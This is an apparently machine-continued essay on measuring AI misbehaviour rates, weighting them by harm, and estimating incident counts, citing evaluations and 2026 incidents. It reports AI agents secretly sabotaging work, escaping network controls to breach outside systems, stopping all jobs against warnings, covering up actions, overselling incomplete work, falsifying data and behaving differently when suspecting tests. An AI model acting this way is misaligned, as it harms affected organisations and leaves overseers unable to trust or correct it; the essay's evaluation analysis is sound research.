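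The best evidence for a general safety trait comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which scored 24 models on 37 behaviors in 904 scenarios. Models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained 60.2% of the variance. Strategic deception, which is not an everyday failure, was the behavior most closely related to this factor. Self-preservation had a slightly negative loading on it (−0.11), while the other behaviors' loadings ranged from 0.23 to 0.96. A general safety score could therefore predict deception well but be useless for predicting self-preservation.

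Several things limit how far this supports the first explanation. Petrova and Burden had fewer models than behaviors, which makes this kind of analysis unstable, and they note that the pattern could arise because developers apply similar training to many behaviors at once. The factor also correlates with general capability (0.72). All 904 scenarios put models under pressure, so the result concerns agreement among stress tests and doesn't establish that ordinary chat measures the same factor.

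Because Petri scores each dimension separately, researchers could test the two explanations by ranking the models on the high-stakes dimensions alone and comparing that ranking with WildChat's. A close match would support the first explanation, and a poor match would support the second. A stricter version would compare only models with similar rates of ordinary failure. Anthropic has already published differences that an overall score would hide. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, while GPT models were the least likely to take drastic steps that nobody had asked for. However, the best models score near zero on the gravest dimensions, so ranking them would take many more runs.

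Researchers could also change one behavior on purpose and see whether the WildChat rate changes. The results would need careful interpretation, because changing one behavior can change others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, pushed three open models toward one trait at a time and measured 23 others. The side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the intended change, and some were unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning a model to be more cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests. A developer could therefore improve the trait it trained for while worsening one it didn't test.

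### Rankings from a single scenario

Unlike an overall score, a rate from a single scenario doesn't average over many situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested 12 models 20 times each in one simulated scenario, in which an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment it has to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in one. The other ten models never did so in their 200 combined runs.

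The same transcripts produce a different ranking if misbehavior also includes interfering without permission but telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6, which tied for the best result on secret sabotage, interfered openly in 13 of its 20 runs, more than any model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which interfered in 19, counting both secret and open interference. Grok 4.3 interfered openly in only 3.

Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are too few to rank models by rate. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true rate of around 15%. They also developed the scenario by trying versions mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's rate may be low only because nobody searched for a version that would make it fail.

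Reports from demanding users can help check for what all these tests miss. Leike's essay calls automated auditing the best available measure of alignment, though "very imperfect", and says its results fit with users' impressions. By contrast, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold incomplete work and sometimes cheated without making this clear on long, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. The author had expected much better behavior based on Anthropic's system cards, and attributes part of the gap to using the models in unusual ways.

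Both accounts can be right. Opus 4.5 could have been among the best models available and still have misbehaved often on this kind of work. But the ranking may not have carried over to this work either. Some people told the author that Codex had less of a problem with overselling, whereas Petri 2.0 found Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 about equally well behaved. The reports about Codex are secondhand and compare two products. A proper comparison would have to run both on the same long tasks and check the work.

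## Rates weighted by how much harm is at stake

A usage-weighted rate counts a rude chat reply and a deleted company database as one failure each, so a model with a lower rate than another could still do more harm.

Suppose ordinary chat makes up 99.9% of use, and the other 0.1% is work by agents with powerful credentials, such as administrator passwords for a company's live servers. Two hypothetical models fail at the following rates per 100,000 interactions.

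| | Chat | Agents with powerful credentials | Usage-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 1,000 | 10.99 |
| Model B | 20 | 100 | 20.08 |

By usage, A looks almost twice as safe. Now let an agent failure be *s* times as bad as a chat failure. Measured in chat failures, the harm per 100,000 interactions is

$$H_A=9.99+1.00\,s,\qquad H_B=19.98+0.10\,s.$$

B does less harm once 0.90*s* exceeds 9.99, which happens when *s* is above about 11.

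| *s* | Harm from Model A | Harm from Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| 100 | 110 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 120 |

The break-even point depends heavily on how common the agent work is. If these agents accounted for 1% of use, B would be better once their failures were more than 1.1 times as bad as chat failures. If they accounted for 0.01%, their failures would have to be more than 111 times as bad.

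### Three figures for high-stakes behavior

The totals above are harm-weighted averages. In general, if *s*(*x*) is the severity of a failure in scenario *x*, the harm-weighted average is

$$H=\sum_x w(x)\,s(x)\,p(x).$$

This is the expected harm per interaction, not a percentage. Dividing it by the sum of *w*(*x*)*s*(*x*) over all scenarios gives a rate that weights each scenario by its frequency times its severity. With *s* = 100, that rate is about 100 per 100,000 for Model A and 27 per 100,000 for Model B.

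A conditional rate covers only a chosen set *D* of dangerous settings:

$$r_D=\frac{\sum_{x\in D}w(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{x\in D}w(x)}.$$

If *D* is the credentialed agent work, the conditional rates are 1,000 per 100,000 for A and 100 per 100,000 for B. Calculating them doesn't require choosing a value of *s*. But if this kind of work became ten times as common, the harm from it would grow tenfold while these rates would stay the same.

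A worst-case figure describes the scenarios where the model does worst, using either the highest *p*(*x*) in some set or an average over the bad end of a distribution. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring social harms from language models, uses the average risk score among the worst 5% of prompts, a statistic called conditional value at risk. This figure still depends on which prompts are in the test. If five of 100 prompts score 0.8 and the rest score close to zero, the worst 5% average 0.8. If 100 harmless prompts are added, the worst 5% becomes ten prompts, five of them with scores near zero, and the average falls to about 0.4.

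Worst-case figures matter most when someone is searching for inputs that make the model fail. The harm-weighted average treats *w*(*x*) as a fixed property of usage, but an attacker who finds a prompt that works will reuse it and may share it, so a scenario's weight can rise because the model fails there. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that engineers of other high-reliability systems, such as nuclear plants, largely don't face this adversarial element.

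### What a stress test estimates

Most stress tests don't estimate any of these three figures. They can't give a harm-weighted average without frequencies and severities. They would give a conditional rate if their cases were a representative sample of the dangerous situations that arise in use, but evaluators usually choose cases because they expect failures.

A stress test does give a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. Sol's 55.4% on the planted-target test is good evidence that some situations produce a failure rate about that high, but it doesn't rule out situations that are worse.

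*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off. Testing on a fixed reference distribution preserves how common each failure is, but it yields too few rare failures to measure. Searching for failures finds the extreme ones but "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation", because it is unclear from the search how likely anyone is to reach that part of the distribution.

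Importance sampling, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) lists among the existing methods for rare failures, can recover a usage rate from a test that deliberately includes too many hard cases. The evaluator draws scenarios from a distribution *q*(*x*) that favors failures, then scales each result by how over-represented its scenario was:

$$\hat r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,y_i,$$

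where $y_i$ is 1 if the model misbehaves in run *i* and 0 otherwise.

The invented coding agent's stress test was half access errors and half impossible tasks. In 1,000 runs, the agent would fail about 50 times on access errors and 300 times on impossible tasks. Access errors make up 1% of ordinary use, so each access-error failure counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Impossible tasks make up 0.1%, so each failure on one counts as 0.002. The weighted total is 1.6 failures per 1,000 runs, or 0.16%.

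The agent's true rate in ordinary use was 0.21%. The missing 0.05 percentage points come from routine edits, which the test left out. Reweighting can't recover failures in scenarios that never appear. The method also requires the evaluator to know *w*(*x*), which is the hardest thing to find out about an invented scenario. An evaluator who also knew the severities could replace *w*(*x*) with *w*(*x*)*s*(*x*) to estimate the harm-weighted average.

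### Where the harm falls

The argument for weighting by risk runs as follows.

1. Most of the harm from a model's failures comes from rare settings.
2. Usage-weighted averages hide what happens in those settings.
3. People give more capable models riskier work, so the problem grows as models improve.
4. Therefore, a figure meant to describe a model's safety should give those settings more weight than their share of use.

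Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how concentrated the most serious failures can be. In July, OpenAI models taking hacking tests with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the ExploitGym test. During the incident, agents working on separate tasks left each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. They were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other. Agents using very large amounts of reasoning were the main drivers of the incident.

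Anthropic then checked 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three outside organizations. The models had internet access by mistake, although their instructions said they had none. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds without finding another case as serious.

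This is good evidence that the most serious failures cluster in unusual settings, but it doesn't show that most of the total harm occurs there. *LLM Harms* (2025) contrasts a medical chatbot that once gives fatal advice with students who routinely use ChatGPT for homework and learn less. The harm to each student is mild, but the total across students could be larger than the harm from the fatal advice.

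In the example with two models, agent failures cause 9% of Model A's total harm if *s* is 1, half if *s* is 10, and 91% if *s* is 100. For Model B, they reach half only when *s* is about 200. Whether harm is concentrated in rare settings therefore depends partly on severity, and severity ratings are judgments. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes its own ratings as "illustrative assessments" rather than validated risk scores. Two of its four criteria, how much autonomy the agent has and how easily someone could detect the failure before it does harm, also overlap with features that evaluators use to decide which settings are dangerous. Someone who selected settings for high autonomy and then weighted them by such a rating would count autonomy twice.

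Turning ratings into numbers adds further assumptions. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), four AI judges score each run from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more means an intentional violation. The benchmark's main result is the share of runs at 3 or above, with the mean score as a secondary measure. The two measures can rank models differently. A model that scores 2 in every run has a mean of 2.0 and no intentional violations, while a model that scores 5 in 30% of runs and 0 in the rest has a mean of 1.5. The second model looks better on the mean because a 5 counts as only two and a half times as bad as a 2.

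Evaluators can often use a range of weights instead of choosing an exact one. Model B is preferable whether an agent failure is 50 times or 5,000 times as bad as a chat failure. But if the plausible range runs from 5 to 50, it includes the break-even point of 11, and the evaluator should report that the ranking is unsettled.

Results by severity level sometimes settle a comparison without any weights. Let $N_k$ be the number of failures at severity *k* or above, let $s_k$ be the weight of a failure at level *k*, and set $s_0=0$. The total harm is

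$$\sum_k (s_k-s_{k-1})\,N_k.$$

If the weights never fall as severity rises, none of the terms in brackets is negative, so a model with fewer failures at or above every severity level does less harm whatever the exact weights. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra had fewer flags than Sol both at severity 1 or 2 and at severity 3 or above. If the monitor was equally accurate for both models, Astra did less harm for any positive weights on those two bands.

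Evaluators can also check ratings against other people's views. *ManagerBench* (2025) asked people and language models to rate which of two options was more harmful on a seven-point scale, and their ratings were broadly similar. This suggests that rankings of severity aren't arbitrary. The agreement is less helpful with a break-even point of 11, because people can agree that one outcome is worse than another without agreeing on how many times worse it is.

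### Failures that averages hide

If Model A's agent failure rate doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 per 100,000, its usage-weighted rate would rise from 10.99 to 11.99. A developer could easily mistake this 9% increase for ordinary drift, even though the most dangerous behavior had become twice as common.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues more broadly that an average is a poor measure of what matters when a few extreme events cause most of the losses. A system can perform very well on average and still have severe failures that the average hides. Nuclear regulators therefore require several independent layers of protection and an explicit analysis of uncertainty, in addition to considering expected outcomes. The same objection to averages applies to the harm-weighted average. Giving disasters a large weight doesn't help if the sample contains no disasters, or if nobody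 knows how bad one could be.

No rate for customer traffic would have included the 2026 incidents, because they happened during the companies' own tests. Even within Anthropic's records, the result depends heavily on the choice of population.

| Population | How often Claude caused serious trouble |
|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 7 runs in about 481 million |
| Hacking tests in the first review | 6 runs in 141,006 |
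| Simulated copy of one incident's circumstances, Claude Mythos 5 | about 80% of runs |
| The same simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 30% of runs |

The rate in the first row is about one in 69 million runs, and the rate in the second is about one in 23,500. Both rates are for unauthorized access to real systems, while the simulation's rate is for severely harmful actions against simulated ones, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The 80% figure is useful for deciding whether to run another such test with Mythos 5, but it would be very misleading as a forecast for an ordinary customer.

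Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The tests also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and the company found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that hacking tests are unusually likely to produce these failures because they push models to be persistent and creative around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. All of this supports a low estimate for customers. But the affected organizations suffered real intrusions, so an account of the harm a model does should include harm from its developer's tests.

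Evaluators write stress scenarios to find such failures in advance, but the scenarios may never occur. Lynch and colleagues write that how much a bad transcript should change views of deployment risk depends partly on whether a similar setup could plausibly arise. Their sabotage scenario requires an agent with two months of project history, an objection that its manager has overruled, new limits on what it can post, and a loophole in the training software that lets it swap a file unnoticed. If each of these appeared independently in one deployment in ten, all four would appear together in one in 10,000.

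However, the exact combination of details may not be necessary. If the model also sabotages work when the project is new or the loophole is different, the relevant frequency is how often a much larger set of situations occurs. Evaluators can test this by removing one detail at a time. Lynch and colleagues found related behavior outside AI labs, including in a simulated cybersecurity agent.

Real agents have also done things that resemble the written scenarios. In earlier work by Lynch and colleagues, models blackmailed a user in a simulation. The researchers now cite a real case in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a programming library's maintainer after he rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it makes it harder to dismiss coercion by agents as limited to invented scenarios.

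Anthropic's incidents suggest the opposite problem, that test writers may miss situations that do occur. Its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise with no solution within its permitted scope and mixed signals about whether it was real. It has since added such a test, and it says that building tests that represent a model's behavior in deployment is an open research problem.

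### Better-behaved models in riskier work

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited it to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, largely because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic says in the system card that the model is its best-aligned to date "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but that it probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it has released.

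Anthropic explains this by comparing models to mountain guides. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder and more dangerous climbs. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Its work is often harder for an average user to follow, which makes its mistakes harder to spot. And because it is usually reliable, people give it more permissions and watch it less.

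Suppose a new model commits reckless acts half as often per risky task as its predecessor. If people give it four times as many risky tasks, and each reckless act does three times the damage, the total harm is 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6 times as great. (These numbers are invented.) In the harm-weighted average, all three factors now depend on the model *m*:

$$H_m=\sum_x w_m(x)\,s_m(x)\,p_m(x).$$

A propensity test measures only $p_m(x)$. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview posed less risk than recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated propensity, and these results made the danger harder to foresee.

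Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely within the company, often with more permissions and less supervision than earlier models, and saw a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped every similar job for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Nearly all the incidents, including the most severe, involved early versions of the model. Attempts to circumvent restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic warns that the cover-up rate "may be higher on other deployment distributions", such as ones where the possibility of a cover-up is more salient.

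The claim that Mythos Preview poses the greatest risk is still a judgment, because Anthropic gives no estimate of the harm from it or from earlier models. The final version given to partners also behaved better than the versions behind the worst incidents. Anthropic limited access, which reduced the number of risky tasks, and asked partners not to use the model where a reckless act could do damage that is hard to reverse. These measures reduce harm by changing where the model is used, even if its behavior stays the same.

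One problem with testing such models in dangerous scenarios is that they may recognize the tests. GPT-5.2 identified tests for scheming almost perfectly. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral test suite, found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic thinks this rate is low enough that the tests, together with its other evidence, give a reasonably comprehensive picture of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

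Whether 29% is a low enough share of transcripts for the model to suspect a test depends on which transcripts those are. If the measured failure rate is 1%, the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and it would otherwise have failed equally often in those transcripts, the true rate is 1%/0.71, or about 1.4%. But suspicion might be most common in the most tempting scenarios. At the extreme, if the model would have misbehaved in every transcript where it suspected a test, the true rate is 1% + 29%, or 30%.

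Suspicion can also make a model behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. In the simulated copy of the hacking incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the 30% rate may overstate what they would do on a real network, and Anthropic is cautious about generalizing from it. Mythos 5 is more worrying because it kept attacking real systems despite considerable evidence that they were real. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage test, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible evaluation and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. The sample is too small to show an effect in either direction.

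Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or try to suppress the model's awareness of them. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours on tests that included both approaches. It had the model respond to a week of real prompts from internal coding work, and ran a version of its behavioral audit while suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness.

The tests still missed the most concerning behavior, which appeared only in later monitored use. According to Anthropic, the automated auditor had trouble faking very long sessions, many of the worst behaviors were too rare to show up in the number of transcripts it had, and a small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of real internal work. A stress test can therefore understate risk even when the model doesn't recognize it as a test.

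### Tests for rare but critical operations

Software engineers have faced a similar choice between common and dangerous cases. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described how to divide development and testing effort according to use. An operational profile lists everything a system does for its users, with the probability of each operation. These probabilities play the same role as *w*(*x*) in a usage-weighted rate.

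Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, show the benefit of allocating repair time by usage with a system that has two operations, A and B. Users choose A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Each operation has ten faults, and engineers have ten hours to fix faults at one per hour. If they split the time equally, five faults remain in each operation, for a usage-weighted total of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If they spend nine hours on A and one on B, the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

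The example also shows a weakness of considering only usage. Spending all ten hours on A would reduce the total to 1.0, which is better still, but it would leave every fault in B. Leaving those faults may be fine if B changes a display color, but would be a serious mistake if B shuts down a reactor.

Musa and Williams give the example of a call-forwarding service that has 500 test cases to allocate. If they are allocated in proportion to use, the most common operation, which handles 21% of the load, gets 105. Recovery from a hardware failure, with a probability of one in a million, gets 500 × 0.000001 = 0.0005, which rounds to zero. Musa's method therefore makes an exception for critical operations, those where success is especially valuable or failure would greatly affect human life, cost or the system's capabilities.

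To correct this, the engineers decide how often they can tolerate each kind of failure. They allow the whole system 100 failures per million calls but set a limit of 0.025 for recovery from hardware failure. Dividing the first by the second gives an acceleration factor of 4,000, and the number of tests becomes

$$500\times0.000001\times4{,}000=2.$$

The acceleration factor works much like a severity weight, but it comes from a stated tolerance for failure. People may find it easier to agree that one kind of failure should be 4,000 times rarer than that it is 4,000 times worse.

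The method also applies to the example with two models. If 10,000 tests were allocated in proportion to use, credentialed agents would get ten. If the developer wanted agent failures to be 50 times rarer than failures overall, the agents would get 500. The evaluator should then report the agent results separately or reweight them before calculating a usage rate, because agent work makes up a far larger share of the tests than of real use. Musa's later article for StickyMinds, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, similarly recommends basing tests primarily on use, with adjustments for critical operations.

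Weighting rates by harm is harder for language models. The call-forwarding service has 11 operations, so its engineers can list them all and know which are critical, but nobody can write a complete list of what people will ask a general-purpose agent to do.

Testing a critical operation twice also reveals less about a model than about conventional software. A program that recovers correctly from a fault will usually do so again under the same conditions, but a model may behave well twice and then fail on the third identical attempt. Even a model that fails 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing two independent tests.

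## From rates per scenario to expected numbers of incidents

The call-forwarding engineers could multiply their limit of 100 failures per million calls by the number of calls in a year to get a yearly limit on failures. Similarly, multiplying a misbehavior rate by the volume of use in a given period gives an expected incident count, the average number of incidents that should occur in that period. The calculation has more parts for an AI model because volumes, rates and safeguards differ between scenarios, and because much misbehavior does no damage.

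For each scenario *x*, let *V*(*x*) be the number of units, such as chat turns or agent tasks, that the model will handle in the period. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of misbehavior per unit, *m*(*x*) the chance that safeguards miss the misbehavior when it happens, and *h*(*x*) the chance that missed misbehavior does harm. The expected number of harmful incidents is

$$E_{\text{harm}}=\sum_x V(x)\,p(x)\,m(x)\,h(x).$$

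Without *h*, the sum is the expected incident count. Without *m* as well, it is the expected number of misbehaviors.

A case from the replay of Codex tasks shows the difference between misbehavior, an incident and harm. An employee asked Astra to add fake users to a staging workspace, which is a test copy of a product. The application rejected the request, so Astra opened an administrator connection and wrote the users directly into the database. This was misbehavior regardless of what happened next. In real use, it would have become an incident if no safeguard had stopped the connection, and it would have caused harm only if, for example, the new records had broken something or given a stranger access.

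### Getting the safeguard factor right

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so *m*(*x*) has to describe the misbehavior that occurs in scenario *x*. For example, OpenAI's confirmation policy multiplied Sol's overall rate of bad outcomes in workplace tasks by 0.43, but the factor was 0.19 for unauthorized transactions and 0.65 for unauthorized messages to outsiders (from 12.9% to 8.4%). The factor also differs between models. Applying Sol's 0.43 to Astra's rate of 3.4% would predict 1.4% with the policy in place, but OpenAI measured 3.0%.

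Strictly, the policy lowers *p*, because it changes what the model does. A developer can include its effect in either factor, but only once. If the test already included the policy, multiplying by 0.43 again would reduce the forecast to 43% of the correct value.

A monitor lowers *m* only if it acts in time. OpenAI's internal monitor for coding agents reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, according to IT Brief UK. That is too late to stop an agent from deleting a database, but a leaked password may still be harmless if staff can revoke it before anyone uses it. A monitor of this kind therefore mostly lowers *h*.

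The miss rate also depends on what counts as a catch. In one set of tests, OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage inside a copy of OpenAI's systems and hide what it had done. A specialized monitor with access to the whole run caught almost all of the sabotage. The production monitoring system sometimes didn't give it top priority, the level at which security staff are paged. The production system's miss rate is the relevant one if preventing harm requires someone to step in immediately.

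Multiplying the miss rates of several safeguards assumes that they fail independently. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases would together miss 1% on that assumption. If both miss the same well-disguised cases, they could together miss 10%, and the incident count would be ten times the forecast.

### What a blended rate hides

Suppose a model handles the following work in a month. All the numbers are invented.

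| | Chat turns | Agent tasks | High-stakes tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | |
| Misbehavior rate | 1 per million | 0.06% | 1% | |
| Expected misbehaviors | 1,000 | 6,000 | 100 | 7,100 |
| Chance that safeguards miss | 50% | 20% | 50% | |
| Expected incidents | 500 | 1,200 | 50 | 1,750 |
| Chance that an incident does harm | 1% | 5% | 40% | |
| Expected harmful incidents | 5 | 60 | 20 | 85 |

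Dividing 7,100 misbehaviors by about 1.01 billion units gives a blended rate of about 7 per million. This rate is close to useless for planning because it is seven times too high for chat and far too low for the other two categories. Applying it gives 70 misbehaviors instead of 6,000 for agent tasks, and 0.07 instead of 100 for high-stakes tasks.

Chat accounts for 99% of the volume and 14% of the misbehavior. The high-stakes tasks account for 0.001% of the volume, 1.4% of the misbehavior and 24% of the harmful incidents. A developer who eliminated all misbehavior in chat would lower the blended rate by 14% and prevent five of the 85 harmful incidents. These are counts of events, so comparing the damage they do would also require severity weights.

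### The chance of at least one

For the gravest incidents, people usually want to know whether there will be any at all. As with the actions in an agent's run, the chance that *n* independent units produce no event is $(1-p)^n$, and for small *p* this is very close to $e^{-np}$. With *λ* for the expected count, the chance of at least one event is

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-e^{-\lambda}.$$

This comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare independent events happen when the average is *λ*.

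| Expected count | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

An expected count of 1 therefore leaves a 37% chance that nothing happens. If the developer in the example first runs a pilot with 200 high-stakes tasks, the expected number of misbehaviors is 2, which gives an 86% chance of seeing at least one. The expected number of harmful incidents is 0.4, which gives a 33% chance of at least one. The pilot will probably reveal the problem before any harm occurs.

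The formula also shows how a test can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The expected number of failures in that simulation is 0.1, so the chance of seeing at least one is 9.5%.

Clustering changes the probability of at least one incident but not the expected count, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. If harmful incidents always come in bursts of ten, perhaps because a faulty update reaches many users at once, then an expected count of 1 means 0.1 expected bursts, and the chance of any incident falls from 63% to 9.5%.

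Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that *λ* is 0.1 and a 10% chance that it is 10. The average is 1.09, and putting that into the formula gives 66%. The correct calculation averages the two probabilities:

$$0.9\times(1-e^{-0.1})+0.1\times(1-e^{-10})\approx0.19.$$

### Testing risky tasks more often

Evaluators can get a more precise total from the same number of tests by testing risky scenarios more heavily and correcting for it.

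Take the 10 million agent tasks from the example, with 6,000 expected misbehaviors. Suppose that 100,000 of them involve live servers or stored passwords and go wrong 5% of the time, which accounts for 5,000 of the misbehaviors. The other 9.9 million tasks account for 1,000, a rate of about 0.01%. In a stratified estimate, the evaluator tests the two groups separately and multiplies each measured rate $\hat p_k$ by the size of its group, $N_k$:

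$$\hat T=\sum_k N_k\,\hat p_k,\qquad \text{SE}(\hat T)=\sqrt{\sum_k N_k^2\,\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n_k}}.$$

Here $\hat T$ is the estimated total, $n_k$ is the number of tests in group *k*, and SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error. With 10,000 tests, the standard error depends a good deal on how the evaluator splits them among the groups.

| Tests on risky tasks | Tests on the rest | Standard error of the total |
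|---|---|---|
| 100 (in proportion to use) | 9,900 | 2,400 |
| 1,800 | 8,200 | 1,210 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,440 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 3,150 |

The second row is close to the best split. It halves the error, which would otherwise take four times as many tests. In general, the best number of tests for a group is proportional to $N_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$, so a group should get more tests if it is large or fails often. The last row is worse than testing in proportion to use, because 1,000 tests are too few to estimate the failure rate for 9.9 million tasks precisely. That split would still be the best of the four for someone who cared only about the risky tasks.

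The second method gives every task in the log its own chance of selection. If $q_i$ is the chance that a single draw picks task *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 if the model misbehaves on it and 0 otherwise, then the importance-weighted estimate from *n* draws is

$$\hat T=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i}{q_i}.$$

This is the same correction that recovered a usage rate from the coding agent's stress test, but here it estimates a total. With 10,000 draws split evenly between risky and ordinary tasks, each misbehavior on a risky task represents 20 in the full log, and each misbehavior on an ordinary task represents 1,980. The sample should contain about 250 misbehaviors on risky tasks and 0.5 on ordinary ones. About 60% of the time it will contain none on ordinary tasks, and a single one would add nearly 2,000 to the estimated total.

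Social media companies use the same method to measure how often people see certain kinds of content. In *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) describe Pinterest's version, in which a model scores each item for how likely it is to belong to a category. When they sampled items in proportion to views, about 80% of the sample scored in the lowest tenth of the range, and about 2% scored in each higher tenth. When they sampled in proportion to views times score, each tenth had at least 7% of the sample.

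They also found a way to reuse the results. They measure the share of items in the category once for each band of scores, then multiply those shares by the mix of bands in any later traffic:

$$\hat r=\sum_b c_b\,\hat p_b,$$

where $c_b$ is the share of new traffic in band *b*. An AI developer could similarly measure misbehavior once per scenario and update the total as usage shifts. This works only if the rate within each scenario stays the same. In Pinterest's test of two content filters, the shortcut got the direction right but overstated both reductions, giving 26% instead of 19% and 36% instead of 23%. (Pinterest altered the published numbers for confidentiality, so the exact gaps mean little.)

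### Scenarios that never enter the sample

Weighting can't account for a scenario that an evaluator never tests, such as the routine edits missing from the coding agent's stress test, because there is no result to multiply. A test of the 10 million agent tasks that omitted the 10,000 high-stakes ones would miss between 0 and 10,000 misbehaviors, and testing more of the other tasks would not narrow that range. In the example, the true number is 100, but an evaluator could learn this only by testing some high-stakes tasks.

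A partial remedy is to draw some of the sample at random from all traffic. If a tenth of the draws are made this way and the rest come from a targeted search, every past task has at least a tenth of its normal chance of selection. No result then gets more than ten times the weight it would have in a simple random sample, which keeps one odd case from dominating the total.

This covers only situations already in the log. Williams and colleagues propose estimating rare risks through skewed sampling with a correction, but they note the same limit for risks from a new model's new abilities.

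### How wide the range is

A model that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. Suppose a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests drawn from agent tasks. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%. Rates up to about 0.03% are therefore compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. In general, the upper limit after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

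A rate of 0.03% across 10 million tasks is 3,000 misbehaviors. The evaluator would need about 300,000 clean tests to support a claim of fewer than 100. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles, so 10,000 apparently clean tests would be compatible with as many as 6,000 misbehaviors.

OpenAI's card for Astra includes a real comparison of this kind, from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm bad data would do, it falsified none in 20,000. The first result implies a rate between about 0.10% and 0.27%, and the second implies one below about 0.015%. The ranges don't overlap, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference in that task. Apollo is cautious about treating such low rates as evidence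 of how aligned Astra is, because the model often said in its reasoning that it was in a test.

OpenAI's internal monitoring found no real cases at the highest severity level in a much larger sample. If the system reviewed 20 million sessions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5 cases per 10 million sessions. That limit applies only to cases the monitor would recognize, in employees' coding sessions, with the models of the time. It could not have ruled out the Hugging Face incident a few months later, which arose in hacking tests.

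When a test does find failures, the range can be calculated from their number. A count of *K* independent rare events has a standard error of about √*K*, so a rough 95% range is *K* ± 1.96√*K*. For Astra's 34 serious flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks, this gives about 23 to 45. An exact Poisson calculation gives 23.5 to 47.5, or a rate between 0.043% and 0.088%. At that rate, 10 million tasks of the same kind would produce between 4,300 and 8,800 flags.

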